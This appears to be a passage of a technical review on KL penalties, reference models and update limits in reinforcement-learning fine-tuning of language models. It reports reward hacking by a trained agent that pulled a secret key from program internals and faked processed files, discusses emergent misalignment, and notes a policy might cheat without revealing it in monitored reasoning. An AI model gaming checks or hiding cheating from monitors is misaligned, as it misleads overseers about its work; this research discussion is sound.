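Lambert's explanation is that in long agent runs the policy drifts too far from the version that generated its samples. A penalty toward the starting model limits this drift only indirectly. Tmax instead used an algorithm that ignores tokens whose probability has changed too much since sampling. Keeping the best checkpoint also reduced the harm from a late collapse.

### When removing the penalty caused a collapse

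Tang and colleagues trained a 104-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. Their system used one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients, and small rounding differences made the two assign different probabilities to the same text. Without the penalty, this difference in probabilities kept growing, the policy lost almost all its randomness, and the reward eventually crashed. With the penalty, the difference stayed small and the reward kept rising.

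The k3 estimator, which they used, may explain how a coefficient as small as 0.0001 could have this effect, because it can push a token's probability upward much harder than downward. If the policy makes a token 10,000 times less likely than the reference does, the upward push is about 1, as strong as a typical advantage. The downward push on a token that the policy has made more likely never exceeds 0.0001. The penalty could therefore have preserved tokens that the policy was about to lose while barely restraining new patterns of reasoning.

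The rest of the recipe may have made the penalty more important. Tang and colleagues wanted to make rare reasoning tokens more likely, so they used an algorithm that never discards a token's gradient and caps importance weights only at 5, a much looser restraint than PPO's usual clipping. After fine-tuning had shrunk the gap between the two programs, the later stages were stable without a penalty. The crash is therefore good evidence that a penalty can stabilize a fragile run, but not that every run needs one.

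*ReToolSQL* reports a milder case with Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. When the model trained at β = 0, its randomness collapsed and its accuracy stopped improving. With the schedule in the table, which removes the penalty from step 80 onward, it kept improving well past that point. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that a temporary penalty can provide some of the benefit with little harm to later learning.

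None of these collapses required a flaw in the reward, so a perfect check would not have prevented them. A penalty that fixes the collapses may do little against reward hacking.

### How checks go wrong

Automatic checks have their own errors. Li and colleagues list several from recent studies:

- AI judges have accepted stray symbols and generic openings such as a promise to reason step by step.
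- Test suites have passed programs that work only on the visible tests.
- Answer checks have rewarded correct final answers that followed from invalid reasoning.

Most checks in a newly generated task set can be flawed. When Ivison and colleagues had an AI model review their original 14,601 tasks, it judged that 76.4% had tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and that another 10.9% had the answer already in the agent's files. They used the same model to repair the tasks and dropped those they couldn't fix. Training on the repaired set raised the 9-billion-parameter model's Terminal-Bench Lite score from 59.8% to 65.6%. Both runs used β = 0, so better checks improved the result without a KL penalty.

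A light manual review of the trained agent still found two clear attempts to cheat. In one task, the agent was supposed to recover a secret key by attacking a cipher, but it imported the key from the program's internals, described this in its reasoning as cheating, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the expected output by hand. Both attempts scored zero, but a weaker test might have rewarded them.

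### When the model and the check share a mistake

Li and colleagues asked when training makes such cheating more common. With a pass-or-fail reward, the best penalized policy keeps the accepted responses, including any wrong ones, in the same proportions as the reference model. If 10% of the accepted responses to a prompt are wrong under the reference model, 10% will be wrong under the best policy, for any positive β.

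Training might not follow this prediction, so the researchers built a model small enough to study exactly. It had 101,706 parameters and solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate the probability of each one at every step. For each problem, the check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, while keeping the total number of errors in the check constant.

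Before RL, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over problems. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training at β = 0 reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model gave the correct answer 97.4% of the time. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The second result varied widely between runs, and in most runs the share rose only slightly or not at all.

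The difference arises because one network answers every problem. Suppose the check accepts "37" on only one of the 64 problems. Training on that problem raises the probability of "37", but the answer is penalized on the other 63, and those updates change the same parameters. If the check accepts "37" on every problem, the answer isn't penalized on any of them. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer mattered.

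They also derived a rule for this effect, which compares the policy's current pass rate with the share of the model's total probability of giving a particular wrong answer that falls on problems where that answer counts as correct. The share gives more weight to problems whose updates affect each other strongly. The shared updates tend to make the wrong answer more common if the share is larger than the pass rate, and less common if it is smaller. With a share of 60%, for example, the wrong answer would become more common while the policy passes 50% of the time and less common once it passes 80%. Other effects in the network were about as large, so the rule indicates a direction but can't forecast the final result.

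A KL penalty counteracts these departures from the reference's proportions, including the helpful ones. In the case where each wrong answer passed on a single problem, raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers among accepted ones to its starting level, and accuracy fell from 0.978 to 0.821. Most of that loss follows from the formula, because if 12.8% of accepted answers are wrong, accuracy can't exceed about 87%, even for a policy that always passes the check. The remaining 5 points or so come from the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.3, the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one rise only 28-fold, so the policy still gives rejected answers on the problems that were hardest for it.

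On this account, the penalty helps only when the reference's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the mix training would otherwise reach. That could easily happen. With GRPO and a wrong answer that passed everywhere, wrong answers rose from about 13% of accepted answers to 79%, so holding them at 13% would have been much better. But although the researchers demonstrated the penalty's harm, they only inferred this benefit, because they tested the penalty only with exact gradients and a cautious learning rate, where the wrong share would have grown little anyway.

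The size of the harm may not transfer to language models either. A β of 0.3 is 7.5 times the common value of 0.04 and 300 times the one DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. The researchers also planted the wrong answers during supervised training, whereas a real agent may discover wrong answers on its own. Still, the result shows that adding a penalty as a precaution can do harm.

It also suggests which flaws to fix first. Li and colleagues started from a model trained with both kinds of wrong answer and compared two repairs that each removed 64 errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the one answer that passed on every problem, and 90.9% when they removed the 64 answers that each passed on one problem. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward stayed above 97% in every case, so a developer watching only the reward would have missed the difference. A trick that works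 on every coding task, such as editing the test file, may therefore be more dangerous than many separate gaps in individual tests.

### Do these reasons apply to preferences?

Some of the same teams also trained on AI judges' assessments. As problems became harder, Tang and colleagues replaced their answer-matching rule with an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model to check whether responses agreed with the reference answer. The *Kimi K2* report describes RL that combines verifiable rewards with the model's own critiques against written criteria. *Kimi K3* (Rots, 2026), an independent reimplementation of the later model's design, lists a reward model that works as an agent. If Lambert is right that these Kimi recipes have no penalty, they come closest to preference training without one. But a model's success doesn't show whether a penalty would have made it better.

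Judging a math answer against a known solution is also easier than judging which of two essays is better. But it can still fail badly when the judge is weak, as it did in Ackermann and colleagues' unpenalized GSM8K run.

When a reward has no outside check, a weak KL penalty may only delay collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained models to write code, with their own confidence as the reward. Across four measures of confidence, a penalty at β = 0.005 slowed the loss of randomness but did not prevent collapse.

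The trade-off in Tmax also means something different in preference optimization. A lower reward usually means that the agent solves fewer tasks when the reward comes from good tests, but when it comes from a reward model, some of the lost reward may be what the policy would have gained by exploiting the model's errors. In the earlier three-response example, a developer who removed the penalty because it lowered the proxy reward would have made the policy worse.

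## What else does staying near the reference protect?

Staying near the reference helps a model keep its old skills, but online RL often stays near enough without a penalty. Penalties of the usual strength do little to preserve variety in the model's outputs. The clearest evidence that a penalty helps preserve safety training comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the penalty also blocked some harmless learning. The reward can keep rising while skills, variety or the effects of safety training decline, so developers have to measure each separately.

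### Forgetting tracks distance

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and under RL. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on old ones. RL barely changed scores on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply in the math experiment.

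The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on prompts from the *new* task, so developers can track it without any data from old tasks. In a toy experiment, a small network learned to sort digits into odd and even, and could forget how to recognize clothing. A curve based on this KL fit the forgetting with an R² of 0.96, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. Lambert's lecture repeats the 0.96 figure, but for the language models R² was 0.71.

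This KL runs from the reference to the policy, the opposite order from the standard penalty. It is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference often gave, which is close to what forgetting means. In the toy experiment, the standard order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. GRPO's usual k3 loss term has the gradient of the reference-to-policy KL, so it may work better for retention than for restraining new behavior.

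Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether distance from the original network affects forgetting. In the toy task, any even digit is a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many labelings are fully accurate. They calculated the accurate labeling closest to the original network's predictions and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the RL one, so RL's advantage seems to come from staying close to the original network.

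RL ends up near the reference because it trains on the policy's own samples. On the chemistry task, a method that learned only from the policy's correct answers retained old skills about as well as GRPO did. SimPO, which learned from fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning. A developer who drops the reference from an offline preference loss therefore can't count on this protection against forgetting.

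### With and without the penalty

*RL's Razor* included no runs with a KL penalty. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters using GRPO, both with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Each run targeted instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They measured forgetting as the average drop in performance on the other two tasks, along with a math benchmark and two safety tests.

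Removing the KL penalty made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Clipping can't explain this result, because training used each batch for only one update. The choice of training data mattered far more. When Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge using GRPO with the penalty, it gained 14.6 points there and lost nothing on other tasks. With supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers, it gained 11.1 points but lost 38.5 on other tasks.

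Chen and colleagues also found that KL and forgetting were only loosely linked, with a correlation of 0.52 across all models, methods and tasks. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on general knowledge, one supervised run had a KL of 39 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while another had a higher KL of 48 but lost 28.9. They estimated each KL from 100 examples, so some of the mismatch may be noise. Even when KL is low, the model's old skills still need to be tested.

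Both studies rewarded correct answers, and removing the penalty may be riskier with preference rewards. Under a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO stops learning from a prompt once every response in the group passes. A reward model's scores usually still differ within such a group, so the policy keeps moving, as it did in the unpenalized runs of Gao and colleagues. Chen and colleagues' simulation with simple bell curves also suggests this risk, because RL began to forget when the target was far from the starting policy. Their evidence supports β = 0 for short runs with checkable rewards, but is much less informative about long runs against a reward model.

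### Why a penalized policy can still lose variety

Many researchers expect the penalty to keep a model's answers varied. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a formal result that if the reference gives every response some probability, the best penalized policy does too and therefore cannot collapse. But some of those probabilities can still be far too small to matter.

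*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes this precise by comparing two responses under the best penalized policy:

log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference responds to a prompt with a good conventional story 30% of the time, a good unusual story 2% of the time, and a weak story the rest of the time. Weak stories score 0. The table gives the unusual story's share under the best penalized policy.

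| β | Both good stories score 1 | The unusual story scores 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 15% |
| 0.037 | 6% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 91% |
| 0.001 | 6% | Almost 100% |

When the scores are equal, the conventional story stays 15 times as common at any β. When the scores differ slightly, as a reward model's scores usually do, which story is more common depends on β, and the two are equally common only near β = 0.037. At β = 0.001, the conventional story's probability is about one in 10⁴², which is consistent with the formal result but in practice leaves no variety.

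A real network may lose more variety than this ideal policy. In Dymetman's analysis, a less varied policy scores better on the penalized objective whenever its gain in average reward exceeds β times its additional KL. Dropping 63% of the reference's good responses, by probability, adds 1 nat of KL, so at β = 0.001 any gain in average reward above 0.001 outweighs the added penalty.

### What happens to variety in practice

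The mode-collapse paper tested this by asking Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the base model already favored. The formula can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because equal rewards should never favor the rarer answer. Sampling noise during training, which Huang, Yan and colleagues analyzed, is a likelier cause.

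The paper's remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), takes the good response z that the reference gives most often and adds β · log[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)] to the reward of any equally good response y. In the story example with equal scores and β = 0.1, MARA would add 0.27 to the unusual story's reward, enough to make the two stories equally common. With MARA, many runs in the number task gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

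Sinha and colleagues change the reward too, dividing it by the response's current probability. The ideal policy then produces each response with probability proportional to its reward, so the method needs no penalty to prevent collapse. It may work poorly for open-ended text, where a vast number of poor responses with small positive rewards could together take most of the probability.

In a creative chat task with Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary RL with GRPO lowered a measure of variety in meaning from 0.220 to 0.193 but raised variety in wording from 0.413 to 0.497. The number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96. The better version of MARA raised that number to 4.62, though variety in meaning was the same as with GRPO.

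These experiments compared positive values of β or changed the reward, so they don't show how much variety a developer loses by removing the penalty. The *ReToolSQL* comparison did include β = 0, and an early penalty prevented a collapse in token-level randomness. But that randomness is only a rough guide to how much finished answers differ.

### Harmful answers after RL on math and code

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5 models before and after RL with verifiable rewards. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points. It rose by 25 points in two public reasoning models that other groups had made by supervised fine-tuning. Their RL runs used a β of 0.0001 or 0.001, but they did not vary β to measure its effect, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

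On BeaverTails, the largest of the five test sets, the share of harmful answers from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of about four times the standard error of the difference. In the average, large improvements in a math model that started out unsafe helped offset increases like this one.

Their theory also offers little reason to credit the penalty. If safety is statistically independent of success across the reference's responses, the best penalized policy is exactly as safe as the reference, however small β is. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic, but less so for preference training, where a refusal may score badly for helpfulness. Without independence, they prove that the share of safe answers to a prompt can change by at most √χ². This bound is uninformative once χ² reaches 1, and χ² exceeds 1 whenever a policy always solves a problem that the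 reference solved less than half the time.

No published experiment seems to have trained the same model on a learned preference reward with and without the KL penalty and reported refusals separately. Chen and colleagues came close, but they used verifiable rewards and averaged their two safety tests with other tasks.

### Narrow training, broad misbehavior

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested whether a KL penalty toward the original model prevents this.

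They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. An AI judge scored the model's replies to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table averages the results over the four datasets, with one run per dataset and setting. The penalty weight λ corresponds to β, but it weighs the KL against a supervised loss, so its values don't transfer to RL.

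| λ | Harmful replies to general questions | Harmful replies in the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The penalty clearly limited the spread of misbehavior, including in a 32-billion-parameter model. When that model was trained on medical data, λ = 0.1 cut its harmful replies to general questions from 35.4% to 2.5%. But the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

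A penalty strong enough to prevent most of the spread also stopped the model from learning some harmless tasks. When the researchers redefined arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but fine-tuning with λ = 0.1 reached 1% or less. On questions in Faroese, though, the penalty slightly improved accuracy.

Adding safe examples avoided much of this conflict. Kaczér and colleagues selected ordinary instruction data that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned model did, and removed refusals from it. Adding 5% of such data cut harmful replies to general questions to about 1% without impairing learning in the training domain. But about 13% of replies to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 1% under the penalty at λ = 0.1.

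Their RL experiment measured only math accuracy, so it did not test whether the penalty would prevent broad misbehavior from a flawed RL reward. A 3-billion-parameter model started at 66.3% and ended at 90.7% with β = 0, 87.7% with β = 0.1, and 61.3% with β = 1.

### Readable reasoning

Developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading its written reasoning, if that reasoning shows what the model is doing. MacDermott, Wei and colleagues trained a reasoning model under different incentives, including a KL penalty, and tested whether a monitor could infer a key hidden fact from its reasoning. After controlling for accuracy, they found that the KL penalty had no consistent effect on the monitor's ability to do so.

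In principle, the penalty could make the policy's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. It discourages the policy from drifting into private shorthand or gibberish. But if the reference rarely writes out a plan to cheat, the penalty discourages each sentence of such a plan, while the cheating itself may take only a few tokens. A policy could then score higher by cheating without mentioning it.

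### The reference's faults

Staying near the reference preserves its bad habits as well as its good ones. When rewards range from 0 to 1, the best penalized policy can raise or lower a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(1/β). If the reward is unrelated to a fault, that policy shows the fault exactly as often as the reference does, whatever the value of β.

In Cho and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 76% of requests about physical dangers before RL, and two RL-trained versions did so for 78% and 70%. The KL penalty probably didn't keep these rates high, since β was only 0.0001 in the team's own run. A reward for correct math does little to make a model safer.

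A stronger penalty can slow the repair even when the reward encourages safety. *Safety Instincts* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's own confidence as a reward for resisting harmful requests. At β = 0.01, 6.4% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.7% at 0.005 and 0.3% at 0.0001. But at 0.0001 the model lost 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding one, and the researchers suspected it had overfitted to refusing. General abilities were best at 0.005.

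## What do early stopping, moving references and update limits guarantee?

Developers who drop the KL penalty to a fixed reference usually stop training early, penalize drift from a moving reference, or limit the size of each update instead. Only early stopping has a theorem that guarantees anything about true reward, and that guarantee depends on a quantity that nobody knows how to measure for a language model. Moving the reference removes the cap on total drift. Update limits keep training from breaking down, but they don't stop a policy from learning to exploit its reward.

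### A stopping rule that can't overshoot

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule under which true reward never falls during training. They represent a policy as a list of numbers for how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. A reward function is a list of the same length, and the policy's average reward is the sum of the products of matching entries. A reward function is therefore a direction in the space of policies, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction.

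Once the parts of the rewards that no policy can affect are removed, the angle between the true and proxy rewards measures how good the proxy is. At 0°, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

At first, training can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90°. But probabilities can't fall below zero, so the possible policies fill a region with flat walls. When training reaches a wall, it has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward, producing the familiar rise and fall in true reward.

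Suppose a developer knows that the angle is at most θ. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is at most φ + θ away from the true reward's direction, so it can't lower the true reward if φ + θ is 90° or less. The developer can work out φ from how much proxy reward the step gains for the distance it covers. The rule is to stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · ‖proxy‖

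where ‖proxy‖ is the gain per unit of distance for a step straight in the proxy's direction. If θ is 30°, training stops when the gain falls below 50% of that maximum. If θ is 60°, it stops at 87%.

No step before the stopping point can lower the true reward, whichever of the possible rewards is the true one. If the gain per unit of distance also shrinks steadily during training, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path. But if the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

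Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments without the rule and in none with it, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss tended to be smaller when the angle was small. The rule gives up this reward because it stops when *any* possible true reward would start to fall, even if most would keep rising. In the four-fifths of experiments where true reward never fell from its peak, stopping early could only lose reward.

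The obstacle for language models is θ. When a model gives one response to a prompt, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward across all possible responses, weighted equally. Almost all of those responses are gibberish, so θ would mostly reflect how the reward model scores gibberish.

The three-response example shows how much the weighting matters. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.69 when responses are weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, and mild training raises the true reward from 1.28 to 1.37. With equal weights, the correlation is −0.65, an angle of 131°, so the rule can't guarantee that any step is safe and would forbid even that mild training. The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues uses the correlation under the reference policy, which developers can estimate from ordinary samples. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments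 of the true reward, or from the amount of data behind the reward model.

### How developers actually stop

In practice, developers stop training when a separate judge's score peaks or when the KL divergence reaches a chosen limit. Neither method has a guarantee like the theorem above.

A judge helps only if it doesn't share the proxy's errors. In the three-response example, if the judge also scored the false answer at 4, the average score would rise from 1.32 toward 4 and never trigger a stop. Published experiments can also have shared errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues stopped their AlpacaFarm runs based on the win rate during training. The judge used for the final evaluation had also labeled the preference data. If that judge overrates long answers, for example, the reward model can learn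 the error and the final evaluation will repeat it.

A KL budget caps total drift without depending on a judge. Gao and colleagues found that it worked about as well as a penalty. Choosing the budget is difficult, though. Under the idealized training described earlier, the three-response policy's quality peaks at about 0.15 nats and falls back to the reference's at 0.56 nats. Any budget below 0.56 nats would meet the quality standard, but a developer would need to know the true rewards to find that limit, and a different flaw in the reward model would change both numbers.

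### Resets hide the drift

Many recipes keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. As noted earlier, i rounds of training at strength β, each run to its optimum, lead to the same policy as a single round at β/i. The reason is that each round multiplies its reference by exp(r(y)/β), so after i rounds (and i − 1 resets) the policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(i · r(y)/β)

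With a fixed reference and rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy's KL from the original model can't exceed 1/β. Resetting the reference after each round raises that limit to i/β after i rounds, so it grows for as long as training continues.

The table applies this to the three-response example at β = 1.

| Round | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model | False answers | Mean true reward |
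|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 nats | 0.30 nats | 12% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.67 nats | 2.21 nats | 59% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.30 nats | 4.06 nats | 93% | 0.14 |

A developer who logged only the KL from the current reference would see 0.30 nats at the end of both rounds 1 and 3, although the policy improves on the original model in round 1 and is nearly useless by round 3. Also logging the KL from the original model would reveal the difference.

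In practice, training rounds often end before the optimum, so the policy moves less than the formula predicts. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 26 rounds at β = 0.001. If every round had reached its optimum, together they would have been equivalent to a single penalty with β of about 0.00004.

The formula also doesn't show which policies of equal proxy reward are better. As described earlier, Ackermann and colleagues got much higher gold scores by resetting the reference than by keeping it fixed with the equivalent β. Resets can therefore improve a model, but they don't limit how far it moves from its starting point.

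### ProRL and trust-region DPO

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) periodically copies the recent policy into the reference and resets the optimizer's state so that the policy can move further from its starting point. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training with verifiable rewards otherwise stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL from a fixed reference comes to dominate the objective. After a reset, the penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the original reference, which helps if the reward is reliable but is dangerous if it isn't.

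*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduced trust-region DPO, which adds a moving reference to DPO. A "hard" update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals. A "soft" update mixes a share α of the policy's weights into the reference at every step. The moving reference was meant to counter a weakness of DPO. As the policy learns to separate a pair of responses, the pair's gradient weight shrinks, so if the probabilities of both responses have started to fall, the loss may be unable to reverse the fall. When the reference matches the policy again, the weight returns to half its maximum.

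The table gives win rates for Llama 3 8B, with α = 0.8 for soft updates and a copy every 32 steps for hard ones. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Base | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

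The gains on the Base model are large, but the DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' earlier paper, not from new runs. Direct comparisons on Pythia models were mixed. On Reddit summaries, trust-region DPO with hard updates beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0% at 6.9 billion parameters, with the rest ties, but it lost at 12 billion parameters with either kind of update. Ackermann and colleagues also found little benefit on those summaries, with trust-region DPO scoring between 1.4 points below DPO and 1.8 points above it.

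Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β with Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and had GPT-4 rate the responses for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL from the SFT model, the methods scored about the same. At high KL, trust-region DPO scored better, and its peak score was higher. This suggests that some kinds of drift are less harmful than others, but the ratings cover only 150 prompts and come from one judge family.

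Soft updates with α = 0.8 barely use the original model. Each step keeps a fifth of the old reference, so after five steps the original weights make up 0.03% of it. The reference is then nearly identical to the policy, and DPO pushes the chosen and rejected responses in every pair apart with almost constant force. The learning rate and the length of the run, rather than the reference, keep the policy from going too far.

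### Averaged references

*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a slower average, an exponential moving average (EMA), to update the reference in online RL. After each step, the new reference weights are η times the old reference weights plus 1 − η times the policy's weights.

They prove a stability condition for the lag, the difference between the policy's weights and the average. If the reward gradient changes slowly, the lag settles down as long as

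(learning rate) · β · λ < 1 + η

where λ measures how strongly the model's outputs react to its weights, in the direction where they react most. The condition doesn't limit the distance from the original model, because the average moves too. Their equations imply that under a steady push from the reward, the policy settles at a fixed distance from a fixed reference but keeps moving at a constant speed with an averaged one. For example, if η is 0.99 and the left-hand side is 0.01 in the direction of the push, the policy moves at half the speed it would have with no penalty. The flaw in the reward takes twice as many steps to reach, but the policy still reaches it.

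The method outperformed GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% under GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.8% on HotpotQA, a question-answering test with a search engine, compared with 29.7% under GRPO. But Zhang and Ba also introduced a new KL estimator, so the averaged reference may account for only part of the improvement.

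### A reference that corrects the policy

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, use the starting model to correct the policy's responses instead of penalizing the policy's distance from it. They show the starting model each response and prompt it to repeat good ones word for word and make minimal corrections to the rest. If a correction earns more reward than the original response, a supervised loss trains the policy toward the correction.

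On four Python benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model averaged 25.2% before RL, 29.3% after DAPO and 33.0% after DAPO with the refiner. Training took 48% longer with the refiner than without it. DAPO normally has no KL penalty, but the paper's settings list a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the DAPO baseline, so that baseline may have been weaker than usual.

In separate runs on dialogue and code, the KL from the starting model rose steadily with the refiner and leveled off under a KL penalty. Without either, the reward eventually collapsed. Ma and colleagues had deliberately raised the learning rate until even penalized training began to collapse, then tuned the penalty to stabilize it. The collapse at β = 0 is therefore evidence only about training with an unusually high learning rate.

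The refiner offers little protection against a flawed reward, because the filter uses the same reward. If the policy gives the false answer from the three-response example (proxy reward 4) and the refiner replaces it with the good answer (proxy reward 2), the filter discards the correction. With the code tests, this matters only where the tests are wrong. The dialogue runs used a reward model, and the reported results were its scores and the KL, so they don't show whether true quality improved.

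### Limits on each update

PPO's clipping blocks updates that would push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one further outside a band. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) stresses that clipping never blocks updates that move the ratio back toward 1.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the ratio is a poor measure of change. Raising a token's probability from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside the band, though the probability rises by only about one percentage point. A cut from 99% to 80% is 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the band. Their method, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), still blocks only outward updates, as PPO does, but decides when to block them by how much probability has moved. In its simplest form, it does so once the sampled token's probability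 has changed by more than a fixed amount.

DPPO's limit is looser than PPO's for rare harm. Any DPPO limit of 0.01 or more would allow a harmful token's probability to rise from one in a million to one in a hundred in one update, because the change is less than 0.01. At a ratio of 1.2 per update, the same rise would take 51 updates.

Qi and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let T be the maximum length of a response in tokens, and D the largest total variation distance between the old and new policies at any token. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward changes by at least

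estimated gain − 2 · T(T − 1) · D²

For 1,000 tokens and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is about 200, although the reward can't change by more than 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require a D of about 0.0002. The theorem gives a reason to keep updates small, but it guarantees very little about long responses. It also concerns the training reward, so if that reward is flawed, the theorem guarantees at best that each update doesn't lower the flawed score.

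### Why small steps don't limit the total

In the idealized run on the three-response example, no update moves the policy by more than 0.0001 nats. Yet by update 500, the policy almost always gives the false answer and is about 4.6 nats from the reference. The KL divergences of the 500 updates add up to only 0.013 nats. For small steps, KL grows with the square of the distance, so the sum is tiny when a large change in the policy is split into many steps.

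Limits on total variation distance add up across updates. If each update changes the policy's distribution over whole responses by at most 0.01, then ten updates can't change the probability of any kind of response by more than 0.1. A developer could therefore cap total drift by limiting both the size and the number of updates. But at 0.01 per update, the cap reaches 1 after a hundred updates, which allows any change, and R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps.

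Limits on single tokens are weaker still. If each token in a 100-token response becomes 1.2 times as likely, the whole response becomes 83 million times as likely, even though every token stays within PPO's clipping range. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem by capping the average drift over the response so far, so that large early changes leave less room for later ones. The cap applies only to drift from the policy that sampled the response, so it resets with every batch.

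### What update limits do prevent

Update limits effectively prevent sudden collapse. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 math problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Without a limit, the gap between the program that generated responses and the program that computed gradients kept growing until performance collapsed, even at a very low learning rate. With DPPO's update limit, the gap stayed small and the model reached nearly perfect scores.

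At most 0.5% of updates caused the damage. Blocking only those that had cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a low-scoring response was enough to stabilize training. But training collapsed when the limit measured change from probabilities that the training program had recomputed, as many open-source implementations do.

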